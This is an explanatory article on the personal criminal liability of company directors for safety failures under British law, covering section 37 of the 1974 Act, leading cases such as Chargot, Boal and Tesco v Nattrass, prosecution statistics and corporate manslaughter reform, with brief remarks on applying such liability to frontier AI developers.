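# Personal liability of executives for corporate safety failures, and its application to AI developers

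## What does it mean to hold an executive personally liable for a safety failure?

An executive is personally liable for a safety failure when a court or regulator can punish them, or order them to pay compensation, because the company they help run put people in danger. This liability is usually in addition to the company's own. Countries differ over what the executive must have done or known, and over whether anyone must have been harmed. Most of the law developed around factories, mines, food and medicines. More recently, lawmakers have considered extending personal liability to executives of companies that build advanced artificial intelligence.

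### The company as a separate person

A company is legally a person distinct from the people who own and manage it. It holds property, makes contracts, commits offences and pays fines in its own name. The House of Lords settled this for Britain in 1897, in *Salomon v Salomon*. The judges held that Mr Salomon did not have to pay his company's debts, even though he owned all but six of its 20,007 shares.

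A company pays a fine out of its own money, so the loss falls on shareholders, most of whom had no part in the failure. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has replied that shareholders also take the profits and that the value of their investment depends on how the company performs (summarised in Reports Legal, 2022). This is a fair answer to the complaint that fines are unjust to shareholders, but it doesn't address how a fine affects the manager who put off a repair.

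Managers are not guilty of an offence merely because their company is, so a prosecutor needs a further ground for charging them. In Britain, that ground is usually section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which makes directors and managers guilty along with the company if they consented to the offence, connived at it or allowed it through neglect.

### The general safety duty

Most British safety prosecutions are based on a breach of the general safety duty, which requires employers to keep people safe so far as is reasonably practicable but does not prescribe specific measures. Employers owe this duty to their staff under section 2 of the 1974 Act and to anyone else their work may affect under section 3.

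The Court of Appeal set the meaning of "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, explains the test to its own staff in *ALARP "at a glance"*. The employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave out a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours a precaution only when its benefit exceeds its cost. Under the legal test, the employer must take the precaution unless its cost is many times its benefit, and that multiple may be larger for larger risks. HSE offers no formula but gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million would plainly be too much to spare five workers bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. Some senior judges have criticised this tilt towards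 safety, including Lord Mance in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), as the trade magazine SHP reported.

Inspectors mostly avoid the arithmetic by comparing what an employer does with recognised good practice. Because a new technology may have no recognised good practice of its own, HSE tells its staff to follow whatever existing practice applies, then ask what more could reduce the risk and weigh each further measure from first principles. A precaution does not become compulsory just because a few careful firms have adopted it.

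Unusually, the employer bears part of the burden of proof. In *R v Chargot* (2008) the House of Lords held that the prosecutor need prove only that a state of affairs at work created a risk of injury. Under section 40 of the Act, the employer must then prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. A jury can therefore convict an employer even if it doubts that more was reasonably practicable, as the Court of Appeal had acknowledged earlier in *R v Davies*.

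Defendants challenged that rule in *R v AH Ltd* (2021). A nursing-home resident had died in 2015 after scalding water entered her bath. Prosecutors charged the company under section 3 and a director under section 37, alleging that the valve meant to limit the water temperature was defective, unserviced and of the wrong type. The director's lawyer argued that the judges in *Davies* had relied partly on the defendant not facing prison, and that Parliament had since introduced a maximum sentence of two years. Lord Justice Bean refused permission to appeal because the House of Lords had approved *Davies* after Parliament made that change.

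### The Robens report and its doubts about prosecution

Britain's general duty came from a committee that saw little value in prosecution as a way to improve safety. In 1970, about 1,000 people a year were dying at work and about half a million more were being injured. The government asked Lord Robens, who chaired the National Coal Board, to lead a review of the law. His appointment remains controversial because four years earlier a Coal Board waste tip had slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan, killing 144 people, and the inquiry tribunal was highly critical of both the Board and Robens (Ashton, 2022, *Reflections on Robens*).

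The committee's report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), described a tangle of statutes and hundreds of detailed regulations. The committee thought that so many rules bred apathy. According to Sirrs's *Accidents and Apathy* (2015), it believed that employers and workers had come to regard safety as the government's job. The committee proposed a short statement of general duties, with codes of practice for the detail, and Parliament largely followed that model in the 1974 Act.

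The Robens committee reported that the average fine for safety and health offences under the Factories Act was £40 in 1970. Factory inspectors made some 300,000 visits that year and prosecuted fewer than 3,000 offences, although they said nearly every visit revealed several. The committee blamed most breaches on carelessness, oversight or poor supervision, and thought that few could "be laid without qualification at the door of a particular individual". It wrote that, because of how industrial firms were organised, a court would very rarely find the complete personal responsibility that justifies prison. It wanted inspectors to rely on formal notices ordering an employer to fix a fault or stop work, and to prosecute only flagrant, wilful or reckless offences that had caused serious injury or could have done so. It wanted much higher fines for those offences, and asked Parliament to state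 very clearly that directors and managers could be prosecuted as individuals.

Some witnesses disagreed. W. H. Thompson, a solicitor whom some 10,000 injured workers consulted each year, replied that criminal sanctions looked useless because in practice nobody enforced the Factories Act. The Trades Union Congress noted that convictions for fire-safety breaches had risen five-fold in 1969, after a disastrous fire in Glasgow, and asked why inspectors should wait for an accident. Ashton describes the committee's position as contentious then and now. The committee's figures do not settle the matter, because a £40 fine, in a system that prosecuted less than one offence for every hundred visits, is poor evidence of what a heavy and likely penalty would do. The point about large organisations is harder to answer, because a bigger penalty does not make it easier to prove who was responsible.

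### The ladder of fault

How hard that is to prove depends on the state of mind the offence requires. In a hypothetical nursing home, a faulty valve lets bath water run scalding hot.

The most serious level of fault is intention, where the director wants a resident burnt and has the valve disabled for that purpose. Safety cases almost never involve intention. The next level is knowledge, where the director wishes no one harm but has read the engineer's report, knows that the water is scalding, and lets staff go on using the bath. A director is reckless if the engineer has warned only that valves of this age may fail, and the director sees the risk but unreasonably leaves the work for next year's budget.

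Negligence does not require awareness of the risk. A director who never thought about the valves is negligent if a competent person running a nursing home would have had them serviced. If the lapse is bad enough to count as gross negligence and a resident dies of it, the director can be guilty of manslaughter, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Under strict liability, the least demanding standard, the prosecutor need not prove any fault. The offence is complete if the water runs too hot, even if the director ordered the servicing and the contractor did it badly.

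The general safety duty is close to requiring the lowest level of fault, since the prosecutor proves a risk and the employer must then prove the excuse. Ordinary negligence depends on reasonable care, which HSE guidance treats as a separate test that does not reverse the burden of proof.

A company and its director can be held to different standards of fault for the same event. In its 2022 options paper, *Corporate criminal liability*, the Law Commission argued that these standards should not differ too much. It concluded that a director should be guilty of a company's offence involving intention, knowledge or dishonesty only if the director consented or connived, and that neglect should be enough only where the offence itself is one of negligence or strict liability.

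### Routes to personal liability

Legislators and courts have built several routes from a company's failure to an individual. They differ most in how early they apply.

| Route | What the prosecutor, regulator or claimant must prove | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative liability (personal guilt that depends on the company's offence, as under section 37) | The company committed an offence, and the officer consented, connived or was neglectful | Not for the general safety duty, where a risk is enough. Yes if the company's offence is causing a death |
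| An officer's own duty (the due diligence duty in Australia and New Zealand) | The officer did not take reasonable steps to see that the company met its safety duties | No |
| Liability by position (the American responsible corporate officer doctrine) | An offence took place, and the officer had the power to prevent or correct it. Knowledge is not needed | No, if the offence itself needs none |
| Certification (a signed statement that the company complies) | The statement was false and, in most versions, the officer knew it or was careless about it | No |
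| Named-manager regime (responsibilities assigned in advance to identified people) | Something went wrong in the manager's assigned area, and the manager had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it | No |
| Civil claims | The officer broke a duty owed to the claimant and so caused a loss | Yes, an injury or a financial loss |

"Officer" here means a director or anyone else who takes part in decisions affecting all or a large part of a company, though each statute has its own definition. Some places have added the offence of industrial manslaughter, which is causing a death at work by negligent or reckless conduct. It carries the heaviest penalties.

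### Penalties, and who may pay them

A British director convicted under section 37 faces a fine, up to two years in prison, or both. The court may also disqualify the director from managing companies, and it needs no further investigation or evidence to do so, according to HSE's *Legal responsibilities of employers*. The director in *Chargot* had to pay a £75,000 fine and £100,000 in costs. The law firm CMS noted that prison might have been possible if the offence had come after the Health and Safety (Offences) Act 2008 took effect.

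Only the individual can serve a prison sentence or a disqualification, but a company can sometimes cover a director's financial liability. According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, a British company may reimburse its directors for damages and legal costs when an outsider sues them. It may not reimburse them for what they owe the company itself, although it may buy insurance against that liability. Section 234 also bars the company from covering a criminal fine, a regulator's penalty, or the cost of defending a prosecution that ends in conviction.

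Insurers are somewhat less restricted. English courts will generally not enforce a policy that pays a criminal fine for deliberate or blameworthy conduct, but the law is less settled for offences that involve no fault. The statutory bar on reimbursement also covers only directors, so it does not apply to a head of safety who is not on the board. American companies are freer to reimburse their executives. Under section 145 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a company may repay even an officer's criminal fine if the officer acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful. An executive who is fined personally may therefore end up paying nothing.

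### The dispute over what personal liability achieves

Applying these ideas to AI requires two terms. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A safety framework is such a company's published rules for testing its models and for deciding when to add safeguards or stop. It typically describes the dangerous abilities the company tests for, such as helping to make biological weapons, and what the company will do if it finds them.

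Supporters of personal liability claim that it changes executives' decisions. They argue that an executive who could go to prison or lose a career will pay for a new valve or delay a model's release, while one whose shareholders would bear the fine might not. Sceptics claim that it mainly produces records, because executives can protect themselves most easily by collecting sign-offs, legal opinions and training logs, without reducing the hazard. Both sides expect more paperwork, since a genuine risk assessment is also a document, so testing their claims requires evidence about repairs, delayed launches and injuries avoided.

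## When does a British director share the company's guilt under section 37?

To convict a director under section 37 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, a prosecutor must prove that the company committed an offence, that the defendant was senior enough for the section to apply, and that he or she consented, connived or was neglectful. The company's offence is usually easier to prove than the defendant's seniority or what he or she knew or should have found out.

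### The company's offence

A prosecutor may charge the director alone. According to HSE's guide for its inspectors, *Proceedings against director, manager, secretary or other similar officer*, HSE must then produce evidence that the company committed an offence, but the company need not have been convicted. Lawyers sometimes miss this, as Walker does in *Directors in the dock*, an article for the British Safety Council that lists a guilty verdict against the company as a condition of the director's guilt.

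The distinction matters when a company has gone out of business. In *Dealing with the controlling mind*, the HSE inspector Helen Turner described prosecutions of two upholstery firms in liquidation. In both, the liquidator stayed out of the case, nobody entered a plea for the company, and the court was unwilling to go ahead without it. If the law required the company's conviction first, directors could protect themselves by winding the company up.

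*R v Chargot* (2008) shows how little a prosecutor has to prove against a company that does appear in court. In January 2003 a dumper truck tipped over on a construction site and buried its driver, Shaun Riley, under a load of soil. Nobody saw the accident and investigators never established its cause, according to CMS. A jury still convicted both Riley's employer and the principal contractor, along with a man who was a director of the employer and managing director of the contractor.

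The defendants argued that the prosecutor had to specify what they had done wrong. The House of Lords held that proof of a risk was enough, because the general safety duty requires employers to achieve a result. Defendants must still have fair notice of the claim against them, according to LCCSA's *R v Chargot Ltd* (2008), a case note from an association of London criminal solicitors. Casemine's *Chargot Limited (t/a Contract Services) and others, R v* reports that it was enough in that case for the charge to refer to risks from driving or using dumper trucks. The risk must also be material, since the Act is not aimed at trivial or fanciful dangers.

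The employer must then prove its excuse on the balance of probabilities. In *R v AH Ltd*, the nursing-home case, Lord Justice Bean summarised the Court of Appeal's earlier reasons for accepting this reversal of the normal burden of proof. An employer has chosen to enter a regulated activity and knows its own operations. In complicated cases, which may be the most serious, it may also be the only party with the relevant expertise. If the prosecutor had to disprove the defence, the trial would focus on the inspectors' proposals rather than the employer's conduct. The company's barrister replied that both sides now call expert witnesses on this point in virtually every case, so prosecutors could manage without the reversal. The court did not have to decide whether that was right.

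A director who disputes the company's guilt on this ground carries the same burden. But under section 37 the prosecutor must still prove beyond reasonable doubt the director's rank and the director's own consent, connivance or neglect.

### Who counts as a manager

Section 37 applies to any "director, manager, secretary or other similar officer", and to anyone who purports to act as one. It also applies to a company's members if they run the company themselves. The difficult word is "manager", because companies give that title to people with very different amounts of power.

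The Court of Appeal narrowed the reach of section 37 in *R v Boal* (1992), which concerned a matching provision in a fire-safety statute. It set aside a bookshop manager's convictions for fire-safety offences because he was responsible only for the day-to-day running of the premises. Mr Justice Simon Brown said that the provision was meant for people with the power and responsibility to decide corporate policy and strategy, and was "not meant to strike at underlings".

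Liability under section 37 depends on a person's authority, whatever their job title. In *Armour v Skeen* (1977), a Scottish court convicted Strathclyde Regional Council's Director of Roads, who had not written a safety policy for his department although the council had told him to. He was not a "director" in the company-law sense, but the court held that he was a manager or similar officer. Turner advises other enforcers to find out whether a person can decide on spending and staffing, set procedures or take on new projects. She also describes a metals company that changed its director after hearing of a pending prosecution, and did so again before a second one. The regulators brought proceedings against the company, its director and another individual.

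A site manager can still be convicted despite *Boal*. In 2019 a toddler choked to death on a piece of mango at an Edinburgh nursery owned by Bright Horizons, a large childcare company. Walker reports that the company pleaded guilty and was fined £800,000, while the nursery's manager was convicted on the ground that the death was attributable to her neglect. She was fined £2,000. The manager of one nursery in a chain seems closer to the bookshop manager in *Boal* than to someone who decides corporate strategy, so the boundary is less firm in practice than the judgment suggests.

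Employees below this rank can still be prosecuted under section 7 of the Act, which requires every employee to take reasonable care. That offence doesn't depend on seniority or on the company's guilt.

### Consent, connivance and neglect

Consent and connivance both require knowledge. In *Attorney General's Reference (No 1 of 1995)*, the Court of Appeal held that a director consents by knowing the facts that make up the company's offence and agreeing to run the business on that basis. Not knowing that those facts amount to an offence is no defence. A director connives by knowing what is going on and letting it continue, without having ordered or approved it.

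A director can be guilty through neglect without knowing about the danger. The leading test comes from the Scottish case *Wotherspoon v HM Advocate* (1978). Lord Emslie held that a court should ask whether the circumstances ought to have put the officer on enquiry, meaning they gave the officer reason to check whether the safety procedures were being followed. He added that the functions of the person's office would be highly relevant. New Law Journal's *Health and Safety* (2007) gives the corresponding English test as whether the officer failed to take a step that fell within the functions of the office and would have helped to prevent the offence.

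An English judge departed from this test in *R v P Ltd* (2007). A six-year-old boy was thrown from a fork-lift truck in a warehouse when it hit another truck, which was carrying an unclamped reel of newsprint on top of two clamped ones. Prosecutors charged the managing director, who also chaired the company's strategic safety committee. Mondaq's *Consent, Connivance or Neglect* (2007) explains that the trial judge ruled that neglect meant turning a blind eye. Prosecutors would therefore have had to prove that the director suspected the truth and avoided asking because the answer might be unwelcome, and even gross negligence would not have been enough.

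The Court of Appeal said this demanded too much of the prosecutor and adopted the *Wotherspoon* test. According to the case summary *Regina v P Ltd and Another*, it sent the case back without finding the managing director guilty, and said the judge should have heard all the prosecution's evidence before ruling. The decision removed a reading of section 37 that would have made neglect nearly as hard to prove as connivance. The solicitor Andrew Bennett wrote in *In the line of fire* in 2012 that it had significantly widened the section, but that overstates the change, since the test was already almost thirty years old.

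*Chargot* made neglect easier to prove against hands-on directors. The convicted director argued that the jury had too little guidance on the meaning of consent, connivance and neglect. By Casemine's account, the House of Lords thought his own statement about his involvement in the work was enough for the jury to infer at least neglect. That inference is natural when a director runs the site, but much weaker when he works at a head office and sees one page of figures from forty sites.

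### A worked example: the failing machine guard

Suppose a factory has a press with a guard that should stop the machine when anyone opens it. The production director controls the maintenance budget and receives a monthly safety report. The reports for March, April and May all record that the guard failed and that operators carried on working. The director does nothing, and nobody has been hurt.

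The company has probably already committed an offence. Its workers are exposed to a material risk, and it would struggle to prove that repairing a guard was not reasonably practicable. The director clearly has enough authority. If the director read the reports, doing nothing for three months looks like connivance. A prosecutor would want evidence that the director had read and understood them, such as a reply or a minute of a meeting. Without that evidence, neglect is the safer charge, because someone who receives three such reports ought to know what they contain.

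The director consents if they reply that the press must keep running until the summer shutdown, because they now know the facts and have agreed to carry on. This is so even if they sincerely believe that the law allows a temporary arrangement.

Leaving the reports unopened is neglect. If the reports stop arriving after May, never asking why is probably neglect too, because the earlier failures gave the director a reason to check. The answer is less obvious if "guard fault, repaired" appears in the reports three months in a row. Each entry is reassuring, but a competent production director might wonder why the same guard keeps breaking. A jury could reasonably decide that this was neglect or that it wasn't.

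Suppose a director orders a repair but never checks that it was done. SHP's *No 'get out of jail free' cards for individuals under H&S law* describes a similar case. A production manager saw that a guard was missing and told the worker and his supervisor to put it back, but he did not follow this up, and there was an accident ten days later. HSE prosecuted him under section 36 of the Act, which covers a person whose act or default causes someone else's offence. He was acquitted after his lawyer argued that the failure was not his, since the company had already pleaded guilty on the basis that its system was at fault. SHP reports that HSE became keener to use section 37 as a result. Under that section, the prosecutor could argue that checking the repair was part of the manager's job.

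The director is innocent if they stop the press, have an engineer replace the guard and see a satisfactory test result, even if the new guard fails the next morning, though the company might still be guilty. The director is also innocent if the site manager falsely reports that the guard has passed every test and there is no other sign of trouble. A finance director who only receives a copy of the report has a better defence to a charge of neglect than the production director, because maintenance is not part of a finance director's functions. That defence would be considerably weaker if the finance director read the report and then refused the money for the repair.

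The shift supervisor, who sees the guard fail every week, probably knows more than any of them. Under *Boal*, the supervisor falls outside section 37 but could be charged under section 7.

### How HSE decides whether to charge a director

HSE does not prosecute a director every time it prosecutes a company. Its guide for inspectors says that a company's offence will probably involve some personal failure, because companies act only through people, but that this alone is not enough to justify prosecuting an individual. HSE's *Prosecution of individuals* tells inspectors to consider the whole management chain and the part each director or manager played. As with other prosecutions in England and Wales, there must also be sufficient evidence and a public interest in going ahead.

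The guide suggests six questions:

- Did the director have effective control over the matter?
- Did the director know of the circumstances, or should he or she have known?
- Did the director fail to take obvious steps to prevent the event?
- Had the director received earlier advice or warnings?
- Had the company received earlier advice?
- Do several levels of management share the responsibility?

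The answers to most of these questions would count against the production director in the example. A chief executive who never saw the reports could cite the last question in their defence, and perhaps the first two.

The Scottish version, HSE's *Proceeding against directors, etc*, covers only what the director knew, not what the director should have known. Inspectors who followed it literally would miss some people who are guilty under *Wotherspoon*, itself a Scottish case. A similar mismatch between guidance and statute caused a dispute in 2003. HSE's guidance said that prosecuting an individual was generally warranted for wilful or reckless disregard of safety, or for a deliberate act or omission that seriously endangered someone. The Lawyer's *HSE prosecution guide for directors slammed by CCA* reports that the Centre for Corporate Accountability, a campaign group, objected because section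 37 requires only neglect. Prosecutors may reasonably save their resources for the worst cases, but directors then face a narrower risk of prosecution than the statute describes.

HSE has a practical reason for restraint in prosecuting managers. Both versions of the guide warn that poorly judged prosecutions could lead managers to refuse explicit responsibility for safety. Under the six questions, a manager who accepts that responsibility becomes easier to prosecute, because inspectors look in the company's safety policy, among other places, for evidence of a person's role.

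Inspectors no longer make the final decision on whether to prosecute. *An inspection of legal casework in the Health and Safety Executive* (2025) explains that HSE set up a new legal division in 2022 and gave this decision to its in-house lawyers, to keep it separate from the investigation.

### Sentences

A breach of the general safety duty has carried a maximum prison term of two years only since January 2009, when the Health and Safety (Offences) Act 2008 took effect. The sentencing guidelines for individuals, as Turner summarises them, set the level of blame by the offender's state of mind. Blame is very high for an intentional breach or flagrant disregard of the law, high for someone who saw the risk or was wilfully blind to it, and medium for a lack of reasonable care. A director guilty of neglect will often fall into the medium category, while consent or connivance suggests a higher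 one. Cutting costs at the expense of safety makes the sentence heavier.

Fines have usually been modest. In 2012 SHP reported an average of about £4,000 for section 37 offences, although some were far larger. Bennett describes the sole director of a property maintenance firm who had to pay £120,000 and received a suspended six-month prison sentence after a 21-year-old man fell through a shop roof and died.

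Disqualification may harm a director more than the fine. A magistrates' court can impose it for up to five years and the Crown Court for up to fifteen. Courts were slow to use this power in safety cases, where Bennett counted only ten disqualifications between 1986 and 2005.

### How many directors are prosecuted

HSE's public database is a poor guide to how directors fare in court because it omits cases that HSE lost and cases under appeal. The more useful figures come from freedom-of-information requests by lawyers. SHP's *More senior managers prosecuted for health and safety failings* and Markham's *Directors in the dock over health and safety* draw on a request covering the years to 2010–11. IOSH Magazine's *Director safety prosecutions triple* (2016) reports another, made by the law firm Clyde & Co. Verrico and Steele's *Most recent HSE statistics show limited action against management*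 gives a detailed breakdown for 2018–19.

| Year to March | Directors and senior managers prosecuted | Convicted | Prison sentences, including suspended ones | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 10 | Not given | Not given | SHP |
| 2011 | 43 | 35 | Not given | Markham |
| 2015 | 15 | Not given | Not given | IOSH Magazine |
| 2016 | 46 | 34 | 12 | IOSH Magazine |
| 2019 | 29 | 23 | 9 | Verrico and Steele |

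These numbers are too small and erratic to show a trend. The sources disagree about 2011, for which Kingsley Napley's *Increased prosecutions of individuals and more prison sentences* gives 31 prosecutions and Markham gives 43. The figures also leave out cases brought by local authorities, which inspect many shops and offices.

Section 37 prosecutions are rare. HSE prosecuted 394 cases of all kinds in 2018–19, according to British Safety Council's *Prosecutions for safety breaches reach record low*, so it brought roughly one section 37 case for every fourteen prosecutions. Directors who are prosecuted are convicted less often than defendants in general, at rates of 79% and 93% according to Verrico and Steele. This gap is consistent with neglect being harder to prove than the company's offence, but the figures don't establish the reason.

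Few directors go to prison. The nine prison sentences in 2018–19 ranged from a suspended term to ten months. Courts disqualified four directors for three to seven years.

HSE has since brought fewer prosecutions overall. DAC Beachcroft's *HSE Annual Statistics and Update on HSE Business Plan* lists 290 in 2021–22, 216 in 2022–23 and 248 in 2023–24, and *HSE Annual Statistics and Report 2025* (Rak and Desbordes, 2025) lists 246 in 2024–25. These totals don't separate directors from companies. If the proportion of directors had stayed the same as in 2018–19, about 18 a year would now face charges.

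### Other statutes with the same wording

Parliament has used this formula well beyond workplace safety. Mondaq gives the example of the Environmental Protection Act 1990, under which a director can share a company's guilt for offences such as unlawful waste disposal. Section 198 of the Data Protection Act 2018 uses nearly the same words for offences under that Act, such as knowingly obtaining personal data without permission. It does not make directors liable for the much larger civil fines that a company can incur for breaking data protection rules. Some statutes leave out neglect. Under section 12 of the Fraud Act 2006, an officer shares the company's guilt only by consenting or conniving. Cases on one of these statutes often help to interpret another, as *Boal* did.

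### Does section 37 miss the leaders of large firms?

A common objection is that section 37 punishes people who own and run small firms while the leaders of large ones escape. The available evidence mostly supports this. Verrico and Steele could not trace any manager or director of a large company among those convicted in 2018–19. Bennett wrote that prosecutors had long reserved the section mainly for the heads of small organisations after fatal accidents. Walker's other example also fits this pattern. The sole director of two companies at a factory in Kidderminster received a 12-month prison sentence for failing to manage asbestos.

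In two recent cases against larger employers, by contrast, HSE's announcements list only the company as a defendant. Four men died in an explosion at Wessex Water's sewage works in Avonmouth in December 2020. The company pleaded guilty to three charges, two of which covered failings going back to January 2013 (HSE statement, published alongside *Fine for animal bedding manufacturer after worker loses fingers in machinery*). In November 2026 the napkin maker Duni Poppies was fined £80,000 after an unguarded machine crushed a worker's hand. Inspectors had taken enforcement action over guards on its other machines in 2010, 2014, 2019 and 2021, which would have given any director reason to ask questions.

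Some of the imbalance arises because Britain has far more small companies than large ones, so most convicted directors would come from small firms even if the law worked perfectly. A fair test would compare how often prosecutors also charged a director when small and large companies were convicted of similar offences, but none of the published figures allow that. Verrico and Steele's finding also covers a single year with only 23 convictions.

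Section 37 applies to large organisations as well as small ones. Strathclyde's Director of Roads was a senior official of a very large council, and the managing director in *R v P Ltd* faced trial partly because he chaired a strategic committee. But liability is harder to establish in a large organisation, because *Boal* limits the section to people who make policy, and neglect depends on what those people had reason to ask about. The owner of a firm with ten employees sets the policy and also walks past the broken machine guard, whereas in a firm with ten thousand, the people who see the guard are too junior to be charged, and those senior enough may have seen only a chart showing that accidents are falling. An AI developer with several layers of management between its engineers and its board would pose the same problem, if the 1974 Act covered the harm at all.

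A prosecutor can overcome this when written warnings reach the directors, as they do in the machine guard example. But a company decides what its board receives. *R v P Ltd* partly guards against deliberate ignorance, since a director who has reason to enquire cannot rely on having failed to do so. It is less effective when a reporting system filters out bad news before the director has any reason to be suspicious.

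Ireland has tried to make the prosecutor's task easier. Under a rule Bennett describes, once a company there has committed a safety offence, the court presumes that one or more of its directors consented, connived or were neglectful, unless they prove otherwise. He thought Britain did not need such a rule because prosecutions under section 37 were rising and directors now faced prison. But HSE brought fewer of these cases in 2018–19 than in 2010–11, which weakens his argument. A presumption would also require directors to explain their company's reporting lines, which they are best placed to know. The courts gave much the same reason for reversing the burden on reasonable practicability. The presumption would carry a greater risk of injustice, however, because a director of a large firm might have to prove that he or she had no reason to ask about a machine in a factory run by someone else.

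## How do courts decide that a large company was at fault?

Courts usually decide that a company was at fault by finding a person who was at fault and treating that person's conduct and state of mind as the company's. For a long time, British judges did this only with people at the very top, which made large companies much harder to convict than small ones. Parliament has widened the group, and since June 2026 a company has been guilty of any crime that a senior manager commits within the scope of their authority.

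Most convictions of companies don't require a court to decide that the company was at fault. The Law Commission reported more than 5,000 convictions of companies and other organisations in the year to September 2020, many for strict liability offences such as breaches of environmental rules. The general safety duty also applies directly to the employer. Deciding fault is difficult for offences that require intention or knowledge, and it was also difficult for manslaughter.

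### The directing mind

Under the identification doctrine, a company has a guilty mind only if a person who counts as its directing mind has one. The leading case is *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass*, decided by the House of Lords in 1971. In September 1969 a poster at Tesco's shop in Northwich advertised Radiant washing powder at 2s 11d. The cheap packs had run out, and an assistant had filled the shelf with packs at the normal price of 3s 11d without telling the manager, Mr Clement. He did not check the shelf, but wrote "all special offers O.K." in his daily record. A pensioner paid the extra shilling and complained, and magistrates fined Tesco £25.

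Tesco had a defence if it could prove that the offence was another person's fault and that it had itself taken all reasonable precautions. It had trained and supervised Clement, the shop manager, properly, so the outcome depended on whether his carelessness counted as Tesco's own. A branch inspector, an area controller, a regional director and the board were all above him. Lord Reid said that the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers act as the company, while their subordinates only carry out orders, even if they have some discretion. A board could make someone else act as the company by giving that person full discretion over part of the business, but Tesco's board had not done this with its shop managers. The House of Lords allowed Tesco's appeal.

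In May 1971 the MP Mr Fletcher-Cooke complained in the Commons that nobody had expected a large firm to escape "simply by blaming one of its managers" (Hansard (1971)). The result was fair to Tesco, which had a careful system and relied on a defence meant for careful employers. The approach caused more trouble when courts judged whether companies had committed serious crimes by looking at the same small group of people.

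The test became more flexible with the Privy Council's *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand. Two investment managers at Meridian, a Hong Kong firm, had used funds it managed to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company. The law required Meridian to disclose the stake once it knew about it, but its board and managing director did not know. Lord Hoffmann held that a court should ask whose knowledge Parliament meant to count under the particular statute. Parliament meant this statute to make large investors identify themselves quickly, so the knowledge of the person with authority to buy the shares was enough.

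British judges rarely applied this reasoning in ordinary criminal law. According to the judgment published by The National Archives, the trial judge in a case against the paper company St Regis relied on *Meridian* to attribute the state of mind of Mr Steer, who managed waste disposal, to the company. The Court of Appeal rejected that approach in 2011. In 2018 a court held that even the chief executive and finance chief of Barclays were not the bank's directing mind on the facts of that case, according to Taylor Wessing's *Law Commission paper on corporate criminal responsibility* (2023). Fieldfisher's *Reform of the law on corporate criminal liability* explains that they lacked authority to bind the bank on the issue in question. In 2010 the Law Commission had seen no pressing need for reform, partly because it expected *Meridian* to make the law fairer, but by 2022 it thought the reverse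 had happened.

### Two transport disasters and a canoe trip

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. Managers ashore had dismissed captains' requests for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and the official inquiry blamed the company at every level. Prosecutors charged the operator, P&O European Ferries, and seven individuals with manslaughter. Mr Justice Turner ruled that a company could commit manslaughter. But in October 1990 he directed the jury to acquit P&O and the five most senior defendants, because there was not enough evidence that anyone whose acts counted as the company's own had been reckless about an obvious risk. Prosecutors then dropped the case against the other two.

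The Southall rail crash exposed the same problem. On 19 September 1997 a high-speed train passed two warning signals, could not stop at a red one and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The driver was alone in the cab, and two devices designed to stop trains passing danger signals were switched off. Prosecutors charged the driver and the operator, Great Western Trains, with manslaughter. One lawyer criticised the decision not to charge any directors, because it meant nobody would face prison for the company's part in the crash (The Independent, *Rail firm charged with manslaughter*). The trial judge threw out the manslaughter case against the company, and prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charge against the driver (Lashmar and Finn (1999), in *Charges are dropped over train deaths*).

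In *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000), the Court of Appeal ruled that a company could not be guilty of manslaughter unless prosecutors proved that an identified person was guilty of it. The judges rejected the argument that the way the train was run was the company's own gross negligence. They also refused to let prosecutors add together several minor management failures to make one gross failure. They left any change to Parliament, which had received a draft bill from the Law Commission almost four years earlier.

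Great Western did plead guilty to breaching the general safety duty, and the judge fined it £1.5 million for "a serious fault of senior management". He could fault senior management because the safety duty does not require a guilty directing mind. In an earlier case, British Steel argued that its leaders had taken care and that any fault lay with a supervisor. The Court of Appeal replied that accepting such a defence would "drive a juggernaut through the legislative scheme".

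Prosecutors had no such difficulty with OLL Ltd, a small company that ran an activity centre in Dorset. In March 1993 four teenagers died on a canoe trip the centre had organised across Lyme Bay. Instructors had warned the managing director, Peter Kite, in writing about poor safety at the centre. In December 1994 a jury convicted Kite of manslaughter, and his guilt made the company guilty too. The judge fined OLL £60,000 and sentenced Kite to three years in prison, which the Court of Appeal reduced to two. Kite both controlled the company and had received the warning, whereas the people at P&O who knew that ferries sometimes sailed with open doors were mostly too junior for a court to treat their knowledge as the company's.

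### Three British reforms

The *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* replaced the old law of manslaughter for companies. A company is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the victim. The way senior management organised those activities must be a substantial element in the breach. Senior managers are people who play significant roles in deciding how to run all or a substantial part of the organisation, or in running it. A jury may also consider whether attitudes or accepted practices in the company encouraged the failure.

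Prosecutors therefore no longer need to find one manager who was grossly negligent. Had the Act applied at Southall, they could have asked a jury to judge the whole arrangement in which a train ran with one driver and no working safety device. They would still have had to show that senior managers were substantially to blame, which is harder when a company leaves such decisions to junior staff. The first company convicted under the Act, Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, had only eight employees, so it might well have been convicted under the old law too.

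Section 18 of the Act bars prosecutors from charging an individual with helping or encouraging the company's offence. Families of victims had wanted directors held responsible for these deaths, but the Act made only the company liable. Prosecutors can still charge a director with ordinary gross negligence manslaughter, or under section 37 if the company also breached its safety duties.

The second reform was section 196 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, which took effect that December. It made a company guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud, bribery or money laundering, if a senior manager committed it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. Parliament reused the 2007 Act's definition of senior management, but section 196 requires one senior manager to have committed the whole offence, whereas a jury under the 2007 Act can consider how several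 senior managers ran the company between them.

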